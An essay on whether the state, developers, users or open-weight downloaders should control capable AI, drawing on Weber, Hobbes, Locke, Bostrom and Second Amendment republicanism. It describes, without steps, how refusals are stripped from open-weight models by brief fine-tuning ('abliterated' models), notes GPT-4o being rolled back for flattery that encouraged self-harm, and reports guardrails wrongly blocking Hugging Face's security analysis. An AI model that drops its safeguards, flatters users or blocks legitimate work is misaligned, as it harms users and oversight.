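# The State Monopoly on Force, the Right to Bear Arms, and Who Should Control Capable AI

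## What the state monopoly on force means, and who can control an AI

The state monopoly on force is the principle that, within a country's borders, only the state may use physical force or authorise others to use it. Political theorists since Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, have defended it as necessary for civil peace. Others have argued that armed citizens are a check on rulers, a view whose best-known legal expression is the Second Amendment to the US Constitution. Both arguments are about coercive power, the ability to make others comply by force or by a credible threat of harm. Since about 2023, writers on technology policy have applied both to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, harmless and harmful, rather than being built for one. Applying either argument to AI requires a clear idea of what the state is supposed to monopolise and what a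 person or organisation needs to control an AI model.

### Weber's definition

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines it as a human community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. Weber defined the state by its means rather than its purpose because, he argued, political associations have at some time taken on nearly every task, and hardly any task has always been theirs alone.

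The word "successfully" makes statehood partly a question of fact. A government in exile may have every legal argument for its claim to the monopoly, but if nobody in the territory obeys it, it is no longer a state in Weber's sense. A state can succeed without ending crime, because an armed robber breaks its rules without imposing his own. But it loses a province if a warlord establishes lasting rule there, collecting taxes and punishing offenders.

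Weber uses "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", so the word describes what people believe and does not imply approval. He says this belief can rest on long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, or trust in legally made rules. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) treated legitimacy as the probability that enough people will hold the fitting attitude and act on it, and he acknowledged that many obey out of self-interest or helplessness. A tyranny can therefore have a full monopoly on legitimate force. The definition does not show that such a monopoly is desirable, so anyone who argues that the state *ought* to control arms or AI has to add a premise about what happens otherwise.

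Territory limits the claim. Weber's monopoly stops at the border, which matters for anything that people can copy across one.

The last element is authorisation. Weber says that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only to the extent that the state permits it. On this account, a person has a right to fight off an attacker because the law allows self-defence. Natural-rights theorists hold that the right comes first and the state merely recognises it. Weber was describing how modern states work, and his description does not settle this disagreement.

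### Permission and ownership

Almost no state owns all the weapons in its territory, yet many hold the monopoly on force without difficulty. Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that there were about one billion firearms in the world in 2017. Civilians held 857 million of them (85 per cent), armed forces 133 million and police 23 million. Small Arms Survey pointed out in a press release that "civilian" here includes private security firms, armed groups and gangs. Figures for state holdings are less reliable because few countries publish them, and the count leaves out tanks, aircraft and missiles, where states have the advantage. Even so, governments plainly do not own most of the guns.

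For example, a licensed gun owner buys her rifle with her own money and keeps it at home, but the law sets who may have such a rifle, for what purposes, and the narrow circumstances in which she may shoot at a person. A court decides afterwards whether she kept within those limits. If she did not, the police can take away her licence and the rifle.

In the United Kingdom, the state licenses individual people to work as private guards. The Private Security Industry Act 2001 makes it a crime to do licensable security work without a licence, according to the Security Industry Authority's guidance, *Get Licensed* (2026). The Authority, a public body, grants, renews and revokes these licences. A guard's employer pays him and tells him where to stand, but cannot give him the licence he needs to work lawfully.

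Mercenary armies are the hard case for the state monopoly on force, as the Wagner Group, the Russian force led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, shows. Los Angeles Times' *Armed rebellion by Wagner chief Prigozhin underscores erosion of Russian legal system* (2023) recalls that in 2020 the Kremlin's spokesman denied that private military companies existed in Russian law. By then Wagner's soldiers had fought in Syria and in African countries. In June 2023 Wagner marched on Moscow, and the security service opened a case for armed mutiny, which carries 12 to 20 years in prison. Fortune (2023) reported that Prigozhin halted a few hours later, some 200 kilometres from the capital, under a deal that gave him passage to Belarus and ended the investigation. Three days after the march, Vladimir Putin said that the state had paid for Wagner's entire upkeep, with more than 86 billion roubles (almost one billion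 dollars) in the year to May 2023. Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) contrasts this admission with years of denial.

The state had financed Wagner and sent it to war, so for a time Wagner was arguably part of the state's monopoly on force in practice, whatever its legal status. But on the day of the march, the state had to bargain with it. Weber's history of the modern state explains the danger. Feudal vassals brought their own equipment to war, and their lord depended on their personal loyalty. Princes built the modern state by taking military equipment out of private ownership, until no official owned the equipment he controlled. The state can still let others own weapons, but it must be strong enough to revoke that permission from someone who wants to keep it.

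### Weights, hosting and safeguards

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer finds these numbers by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large panel of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

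The file does nothing until a computer runs it, and whoever runs the computer is the model's host. When the developer is the host, a user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer without having access to the weights. The developer can read the traffic, refuse a request, or close an account. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned and reported the accounts of customers it found using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

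Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for its user. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and staff or software that watch for abuse.

Developers give outsiders very different degrees of access to their models. The Safety Report puts Flamingo, a Google model that users cannot reach at all, at the closed end of the range. The next levels are chatbot applications, then connections that let other software call the model, then services that let customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Developers give more access still when they release open weights, as DeepSeek in China did with R1, because anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

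Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a model from their own copy of the file can easily switch off any filter that came with it. Removing the refusals in the weights takes slightly more work. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that this can be done in minutes with a few dozen examples. People also share the modified models. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated", the term for models with their refusals removed, returns more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make them harder to remove.

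Developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to extract from a model by filtering it out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Several teams have reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but in a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, one version of filtering was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in attacking and defending computer networks.

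*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the weakness of safeguards to argue against restricting open release. Researchers had stripped refusals from the downloadable Llama-2, and also from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. The paper is right that closed weights do not make safeguards secure, and trick prompts (jailbreaks) work on both kinds of model. But a fine-tuning service runs on the company's machines, so the company can inspect what customers train on and shut the service down, which it cannot do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy on their own computer.

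Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not have withdrawn the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. A site such as Hugging Face can deter casual users by taking a model down, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it and post it elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer's last effective decisions therefore come before publication, as *Toward a Threat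 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes.

Closed weights can also get out through theft or a leak. The Safety Report reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but called it doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Four possible holders of control

**The state** could keep the weights of a powerful model and run it on its own machines. It could also let a company hold the weights and run the model, and govern the company through licences, inspections and orders to suspend service. The second arrangement meets Weber's standard, as it does for privately owned guns and private security guards, so long as the company obeys and the state could compel it if it did not.

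**The developer** has control when it keeps the weights private, hosts the model, sets the limits and can withdraw access. Weber says that a big bank has power over other banks if its market position lets it dictate terms to them, but that it has authority only if they obey its orders simply because they are orders. He adds that the change from one to the other is gradual. A company that writes terms of use for customers who can go elsewhere is like the bank, but becomes less like it as customers come to depend on the company. One such customer may be an army, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Developers disagree about how much control to keep. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that open weights were at least as likely to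 hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

**The individual user** of a hosted model can instruct it only within the developer's limits. Hugging Face met those limits in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. CBS News reports that when the company tried to investigate, the guardrails on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models. A user-loyal AI would put the interests and instructions of the person using it ahead of those of its developer or the state. A hosted service could in principle owe its users this loyalty by law, much as a solicitor does, so they would not have to download a model, but they would depend on somebody to enforce the duty.

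**Anyone who downloads the weights** is a group that includes universities, firms, foreign governments and criminal gangs as well as private citizens at home, and nobody can admit some of them and exclude the rest. Fewer of them can use the largest open models, which Tse and colleagues observe need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. People without the hardware can rent it, but the rental firm can refuse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models several months behind frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

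A state can still forbid harmful uses of a downloaded model and prosecute people who break the law with it, as it does with privately owned guns. But it can no longer stop those uses by giving an order to a single company. Open weights therefore leave the state's legal claim unchanged but make it harder to enforce successfully, as Weber's definition requires.

People who follow Hobbes in arguing for concentrated power would want the state to hold the most dangerous AI capabilities itself or decide who may hold them. Those in the militia tradition, who argue for distributing power, would want so many citizens to have capable AI that no government or company could use it to dominate them or take it away.

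Developer control satisfies neither group. The first group objects that it leaves a potentially decisive power with a private organization. In the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith compares a company that insists on full control of frontier AI to one that insists on owning nuclear weapons. His comparison assumes that AI will become that powerful, which he expects and others dispute. The second group objects that a handful of firms that can cut off any customer look too much like the concentrated power it wants to prevent. The first group might still accept developer control as second best because a government can supervise five companies more easily than five million people who have downloaded a model. The second might accept it because having five suppliers leaves a citizen less vulnerable than having only one.

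## The argument for concentrating control in the state

The case for state control of powerful AI starts from an argument that Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, near the end of the English civil wars. Hobbes, in *The Leviathan*, asked how people would live if nobody had the power to enforce rules on them. He concluded that they would fight, and that they should therefore want one ruler or one assembly strong enough to overawe everybody. His reasoning in chapters 13 to 17 comes down to five steps:

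1. People are roughly equal in their ability to kill one another.
2. They want things that they cannot all have, and some of them enjoy conquest for its own sake.
3. Without a power above them all, even peaceable people have reason to strike first.
4. Promises do not remove that reason. Only a superior force can, by making it safe to keep the peace.
5. Everyone therefore has reason to hand over the right of governing themselves to one man or one assembly, provided that everyone else does the same.

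People who apply this argument to AI add the premise that capable AI lets small groups do about as much damage as a state can. If so, the state has to control capable AI or lose the superior force that peace depends on.

### Testing Hobbes's steps

Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that although people differ in strength, the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Firearms have since made this easier, and AI might do the same if many people had equally good systems. But if one group had a far better system than anyone else, the likely result would be conquest rather than a war of all against all.

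Hobbes also held that a conqueror who spares people in return for their obedience becomes their sovereign, just as a ruler chosen by agreement does. His argument therefore supports having a supreme power but doesn't show that it must be the existing government. By this standard, a company with overwhelming AI could become sovereign. Noah Smith and the technology analyst Ben Thompson have raised this possibility in criticizing a company that wants to control its own models.

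The claim that peaceable people have reason to strike first is harder to defend. Hobbes imagines someone who farms and builds, and whose neighbours may join forces to take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty. Most of them may want only to be left alone, but he cannot be sure which ones. If he only defends himself while the ambitious ones add to their power, he will eventually lose. Hobbes concludes that such a person should master as many people as he can, until nobody is strong enough to endanger him.

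Hobbes reminded readers who doubted this that they locked their doors at night and carried arms on journeys, although they lived under laws and armed officers. Locking a door shows that people fear some of their neighbours, but not that they would do well to attack them. Attacking makes sense only if it works better than defending. The step from fear to attack therefore depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or withstand an attack. It also depends on whether fear of retaliation can keep the peace, as it may between states. Hobbes admitted that the war of all against all had never been general throughout the world. His examples were the native peoples of America, whom he described in ignorance, and civil war, which his readers knew at first hand.

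Agreements alone will not end the danger because, as Hobbes wrote, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says that everyone should seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and a person who disarms before his neighbours has little hope. A sovereign changes this by punishing whoever breaks the peace. Hobbes thought that even a large group could not keep the peace without a single command. If its members all follow their own judgement, they hinder one another, and a few people who act together can defeat them. If they unite for one war, they fall out after the victory.

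All this shows only that people need an enforcer they can rely on. Hobbes thought they must give all their power to one man or one assembly, but a federation with shared courts and a shared army can also enforce agreements.

### When threats do not work

Hobbes thought the strength a common power needs depends on its enemy, so he gave no fixed figure. The power must be strong enough that the enemy does not think an attack worth trying. A state that can overawe people armed with rifles might therefore fail to overawe people armed with capable AI.

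The AI premise combines two dangers. The first is that a group might use AI to kill a great many people, for instance by making a pathogen, but still be unable to resist arrest. The state would keep its monopoly on force but would have failed to protect its citizens, and protection is why, according to Hobbes, they obey it. The second is that the group might become able to resist arrest, in which case the state would no longer hold the monopoly as Weber defines it. This would be much harder, because the group would have to hold out against an army that can also use AI. A government with frontier models might keep its lead over a group whose downloaded model was several months behind. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about destruction than as a claim about defeating a state.

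In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out what would follow if mass destruction became easy. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Keeping the easy method secret would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and banning the ingredients would fail because glass and metal are everywhere.

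Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, there is no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

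Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. They are a problem for Hobbes, who put fear of death first among the passions that incline men to peace. A sovereign cannot use that fear to control someone willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which in a country of 60 million would mean over 60 people. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some technologies a single person would be enough. The police would have to stop them while they were still preparing.

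How urgent this is depends on how much damage an attack would do as well as how easy it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions with a year's work, civilisation would probably last only a few years. So an AI that helped equally with both projects would be dangerous mainly because of the pathogen.

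Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" for the worst cases. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious activity and alert officers, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about 140 dollars per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread in days, he suggests that states could develop it in advance and keep it largely on standby. He grants that even a standby system could make oppression more likely.

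The case for such surveillance depends on the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction, and warned about relying too much on governance. Bostrom also deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks of surveillance out of his analysis. He gives a reason for this but does not claim it is decisive.

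One of his milder proposals fits AI better. To reduce the risk from engineered pathogens, a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Hosted AI works the same way, whereas releasing open weights is more like selling everyone the machine.

### A state too weak or too strong

Samuel Hammond expects AI to weaken governments even if nobody uses it for mass murder. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, he imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, protect it with impenetrable walls and lead underwear, or have the state inspect everyone's glasses and punish offenders. An agreement not to use the glasses would not last, because each person gains by using them, even if everybody would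 prefer a world without them.

Hammond reads Hobbes as describing a negative externality, a harm that one person's action imposes on others. Where people can do each other a lot of harm, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. This stretches Hobbes's argument considerably. If neighbours could see through each other's walls, they would have a serious grievance but no reason to kill each other preemptively, and courts or thicker walls might be enough to resolve it.

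Hammond thinks liberal governments will lose power relative to companies, which will adopt AI faster and under fewer legal limits. Suppose AI could detect lies almost perfectly. The accused could refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of an employee. AI would also give the government more to do. In Hammond's imagined timeline for the 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that audits dwindle. Regulators can enforce only a small fraction of the rules they are responsible for. People turn to private arbitration and security, and by the 2040s some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations.

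Hammond says this puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between an AI Leviathan that restores order through pervasive surveillance and the collapse of the state into territories run by private organisations. He thinks other outcomes are possible, and wants governments to use AI themselves, give up functions it makes obsolete, and encourage defensive technology. He also values open-source AI as a check on a monopoly by the state or a few companies. But he warns that if people gain the means of attack faster than defences can adapt, open release could bring about the AI Leviathan its supporters fear.

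Hammond's main evidence for collapse is the English Civil War, which he links to the spread of cheap printing. Printing made it easier for dissenters to find one another, especially after legal controls on the press almost completely failed in 1643. But the war began in 1642, Europe had already had the printing press for two centuries, and Hammond calls the causes complex. He also credits printing with eventually helping to produce stronger, more centralised states. The prediction that governments will clamp down has better support. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, the United States expanded surveillance and airport checks, and these measures have outlasted the fear of another attack.

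Hammond later developed the argument in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which considers AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state and society are balanced closely enough for liberty to survive. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan", which suppresses society, or an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order or protect rights. Hammond's earlier essays gave Switzerland, with its 26 largely self-governing cantons, as an example of the balance, and Afghanistan as a place where a weak state left the Taliban to provide order.

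Bullock and his co-authors describe several ways AI could push a country out of the corridor. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI would let them analyse huge streams of data about what people do. Cheap monitoring could also bring near-perfect enforcement of laws that rely on police to overlook small breaches. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions.

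Citizens and criminals could use AI too. They could hide money in complex financial structures or invent false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce too much activity for officials to follow. Groups that coordinate thousands of agents could outperform older institutions or help to organise a coup.

AI could take over government decisions that now depend on the judgement of many officials. Bullock and colleagues expect this to make decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent, but they also fear that very few people would end up controlling the whole system. A ruler who controlled it would need fewer officials to cooperate, much as a ruler with armed machines would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse orders. If citizens let "digital twins", AI models of their own preferences, vote on their behalf, they could have a say on many more questions, but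 whoever controlled the models could distort the result.

Since the same technology can strengthen either side, much depends on who adopts it sooner and uses it well. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. Their remedies include human oversight of automated decisions and privacy technology that reveals one fact about a person without exposing the whole record. But they have no way of measuring the corridor, so a government could not use their framework to tell how much control is too much.

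### Locke's lions, legitimacy and rival states

John Locke argued against trusting an absolute ruler for protection in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). In section 93 of the second treatise, he mocks people who take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". In Locke's view, people leave the state of nature when they have a common authority to settle their disputes. An absolute ruler's subjects can appeal to him over quarrels with each other, but they have no one to judge their quarrels with him. They are also worse off than in the state of nature, because they have lost the liberty to defend their rights and he has gained an army. A government with sole control of the most capable AI could hold similar power over its citizens.

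A follower of Hobbes can reply that civil war is worse than a bad ruler, and that a ruler gains from safe and productive subjects. Locke partly agrees, saying an absolute ruler keeps his subjects from hurting one another for the same reason an owner protects working animals. But that protection lasts only as long as the ruler needs their work, and AI might do that work instead.

But Locke does not want everyone to keep the power to punish. In his political society, people give that power up to the community, which makes laws through a collective legislature and exempts nobody from them. His objection therefore rules out unlimited state control of AI but allows control under law, if courts and legislators can stop the government from misusing the AI. That will be difficult if the AI helps the government to watch or outmanoeuvre them.

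Weber's definition raises the separate problem of legitimacy. Hobbes can explain why frightened people need a superior force, but they may still deny that a particular government has the right to be that force. He would answer that subjects authorise their sovereign when each gives up the right of self-government on condition that the others do. Yet he also accepts submission to a conqueror. Bostrom likewise acknowledges that his hypothesis allows for a dominant superpower imposing safety on everyone else, whether or not its means are fully legitimate. Such a power might prevent a catastrophe and still lack legitimacy in Weber's sense. Without legitimacy, it would also find enforcement harder, because people who regard surveillance of their computers as an abuse are less likely to report a neighbour's dangerous model.

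Another problem with Hobbes's argument is that it seems to apply to states as well. If individuals cannot be safe without a power above them, neither can states, and there is no power above states. Hobbes acknowledged that kings face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on each other, but he said this did not cause the same misery, because kings protect their subjects' industry in the process. That answer was reasonable in 1651, but it is a poor one for a world in which the United States and the Soviet Union once had some 70,000 nuclear warheads between them.

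Bostrom accepts that full protection would take a global authority able to restrain governments. He warns that better surveillance at home might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Defenders of state control can reply that states are few and easy to identify, and have a lot to lose, so deterrence is more likely to work on them than on a secret group. That is a reason to prefer a handful of governments to millions of private holders, but it does not help a government whose citizens can download a dangerous model from abroad, unless that government can reach an agreement with the developer's country.

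### Regulating, commanding and owning

A state *regulates* AI when private holders keep it and the law limits what they may do with it. It *commands* AI when it can also tell the holders what to do with it, for example by ordering a company to run a model for the army or to remove a safeguard. It *owns* AI when it has the weights and runs them on its own machines.

Hobbes's five steps most directly support regulation. They require that no private holder of capable AI be able to defy the state, and a state meets that requirement if it can find the computers running the AI and switch them off. Regulating developers before release may also avoid the need for mass surveillance like Bostrom's Panopticon, because a few companies are easier to supervise than millions of people with downloaded models.

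The argument for letting the state command private AI, rather than only regulate it, also assumes that the state cannot protect its citizens without using that AI itself, perhaps because an attacker has AI too. Hobbes would readily allow such command, since his sovereign may use everyone's strength and means as he thinks expedient for peace and defence. Locke would allow it within the law, because members of his society lend their force to carry out the community's judgments. Command carries a greater risk of abuse than regulation. A regulated company can refuse to help with surveillance that the law does not require, but under a general power of command it would have to comply.

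The case for state ownership is that the state cannot count on any private holder to obey when it matters, as Russia could not count on Wagner. If a model ever enabled its holder to defeat the state, nobody could enforce a licence on that holder. For weaker models, the argument supports only regulation or command.

In Hammond's timeline, the US government cannot build its own cloud computing and depends on contractors for much of its work. This suggests a more modest reason for state ownership, one that supports a government having capable AI but not forbidding everyone else to have it. If the state owned the only frontier models, no company could refuse an unlawful order to use them, and citizens would have no comparable system for checking the government's claims.

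## The argument for distributing power among citizens

The case for spreading coercive power comes from the republican tradition, a line of political thinkers who held that people are free only if they have no master. They worried less about armed neighbours than about a ruler with an army. They wanted a militia, meaning citizens armed and organised for common defence, to do most of what professional soldiers would otherwise do. Americans adopted the idea in the Second Amendment, added to the Constitution in 1791.

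### From Machiavelli to Madison

Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic in the early sixteenth century, distrusted hired soldiers and organised a militia to replace them, not to protect Florentines from their own government. The legal scholar David Williams (1991), in *Civic Republicanism and the Citizen Militia*, cites the political theorist Wendy Brown's reading of Machiavelli, in which the armed citizens are the state itself rather than a counterweight to it. Spanish troops overran the militia at Prato in 1512, and the republic fell soon afterwards.

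James Harrington, writing in England in the 1650s, added an economic condition. As the constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson explains in *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989), Harrington thought citizens needed enough property to be safe from coercion by employers and landlords. If these independent landowners also had arms, they could defend a republic against foreign kings and against demagogues at home. In the next century, *Cato's Letters*, by John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon, aimed the argument more directly at governments. One of the letters describes despotism as a war by an armed tyrant on his unarmed subjects.

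The best-known American version of this argument comes from the debate over the Constitution. The draft gave the federal government almost complete authority over the army and the militia, and its opponents objected that this took away the states' main defence against federal power. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 46* (1788) by supposing that the federal government had raised the largest army the country could support. By the best estimates he knew, that was one person in a hundred, or one in 25 of those able to bear arms, for a total of 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million would oppose them, outnumbering them by between 16 and 20 to one.

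Madison relied on the militia's organization as well as its numbers. Its members would serve under officers chosen from among themselves, and state governments they trusted would direct them. He thought the peoples of Europe might overthrow their kings with arms alone, and he was certain they would if they also had local governments of their own choosing and officers loyal to them. He also thought the militia would never have to fight the army, because that would require voters to keep electing traitors and paying for the army while the danger grew.

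The gun-rights scholar Dave Kopel, in notes on *Federalist No. 46*, judges that Madison was right about this last point for about 150 years. The United States now keeps a large permanent army, although the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty are about 0.4 per cent of the population, well within Madison's limit. The bigger change is in equipment. Lund and Winkler, two law professors who disagree about gun control, point out in their joint account, *The Second Amendment*, that eighteenth-century civilians kept at home the same weapons they would have carried in the militia. Soldiers today have weapons that civilians do not, and Lund and Winkler say that virtually nobody thinks an armed populace could defeat those soldiers in battle.

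### Power that its holder never uses

The republican argument has four steps:

1. People who live under someone's unchecked power are unfree, even if that person never uses it.
2. A government that alone holds the means of force has unchecked power over its citizens.
3. When citizens also have arms, oppressing them costs the government more, so it is less likely to try.
4. Citizens should therefore hold arms widely enough that neither the government nor any faction can dominate the rest.

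The standard modern form of the opening claim comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may leave him alone for years, but the slave must keep the master's goodwill and knows it could end at any time.

A firm that has rebuilt its business around one provider's hosted AI may be in a milder form of the same position. If the provider can cut the firm off without giving a reason, and no other provider is nearly as good, the firm has to stay on good terms with it even if it never makes a threat. A citizen whose government had the only frontier models would be worse off, since the firm's owners can at least close the business and do something else.

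A person can accept this idea of freedom without supporting an armed citizenry. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit describes two remedies for domination. One gives the weaker party enough power to defend itself. The other, which he prefers, is a constitution that uses laws, courts and elections to keep the stronger party in check. Defenders of the militia reply that courts have no soldiers, so something else must be able to enforce their rulings when a government ignores them. Levinson suggests that an armed populace might be the ultimate check of this kind, and borrows the idea of a "checking value" from a scholar who had applied it to the free press.

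Arms can also create domination, because a man with a gun has unchecked power over a neighbour without one. Williams reports Brown's prediction that Americans, armed as they are now, would use their guns against women and young Black men rather than against tyrants. The same problem arises with AI. A violent husband who uses a capable model to track his wife dominates her more than a distant government does, and giving her the same model may not undo the harm.

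### Individuals or an organised people

Everyone in this tradition speaks of arming "the people", which can mean each person separately or all of them acting together. Levinson relies on founding-period statements by George Mason of Virginia and the Federal Farmer, a pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, that the militia was the whole people. On this reading, private citizens must be able to keep arms in case the government has to be resisted. The nineteenth-century judge Thomas Cooley argued that if only enrolled militiamen had the right, a government could defeat its purpose by enrolling hardly anyone. Levinson does not welcome this conclusion, so he calls the amendment embarrassing for liberals like himself, who favour strict gun laws.

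Williams agrees that republicans believed in a right of resistance but denies that it belonged to individuals. The state helped create the militia he describes by gathering the citizens, training them and making sure that all were included. This militia could put down a rebellious faction for the state or resist a corrupt government for the people. People who buy guns for their own reasons, he argues, are only part of society, and nothing ensures that they will use them for the common good. Because the universal militia has disappeared, Williams concludes that the amendment as written is out of date. He would leave arms with the government for now, and admits that this is a "profoundly unrepublican condition".

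Early American practice fits Williams's view better than it fits a right to own weapons free of regulation. Winkler, writing separately from Lund, lists laws that required armed citizens to attend musters, where officials inspected their guns. Some governments sent people door to door to compile registers of militia weapons. They also barred enslaved people and those loyal to Britain from having guns, so "the whole people" excluded many residents.

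Winkler denies that the Second Amendment protects a right to revolt. *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment*, a reply to Levinson, calls that idea an "insurrectionist theory" that would threaten the rule of law. The objection is strong against an individual right, since a government could hardly enforce any law if each armed citizen were entitled to decide when it had become a tyranny. It is weaker against Williams's militia, whose members would have to decide together. But that militia depends on the state to organise it, and, as Cooley worried, a government planning to abuse its power could let it decay. The Supreme Court has since moved away from both republican readings, basing an individual right on self-defence in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

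Applied to AI, Levinson's reading would support letting each person download a capable model. On Williams's reading, open weights would be closer to a gun shop, because they would give power to those who want it and own the hardware, without organising them or including everyone else.

### The Second Amendment as a right to technology

In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Katherine Boyle (2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing that all technology is a kind of force. She observes that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that names a particular technology, and calls the technology industry the "enforcement layer" for Americans' other rights. Her evidence is mostly the military history of Silicon Valley. In 1960 Lockheed, which was building the Polaris missile, had six times as many employees there as Hewlett-Packard. In 1965 the Defense Department bought 72 per cent of all integrated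 circuits, a figure she takes from Chris Miller's *Chip War*.

Harrington would have disliked the conclusion Boyle draws from this history. She praises companies for arming the nation's professional military and wants them to keep serving the national interest. That may be good defence policy, but it strengthens the state, which the militia was supposed to restrain. Boyle does say that Americans have a right to use technology as personal expression, leverage and, if necessary, force, but she doesn't explain how they would use it against their own government, and she never mentions AI. She also writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm that would profit from a right to build and sell technology freely. Her argument could be correct despite this interest.

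Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a newsletter post from July 2026, applies the Second Amendment to AI. The group, which supports gun rights, was writing after the public had lost open access to Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days. Campaigners for technological freedom usually appeal to the First Amendment, which protects speech. The group grants that AI is dangerous, and thinks the Second Amendment suits dangerous technology better because it is already premised on people holding dangerous things. Applied to AI, the amendment would protect a right to create, sell, buy and possess it. The group also expects the benefits of spreading such technology to solve the problems. This is more a prediction about offence and defence than an argument about tyranny.

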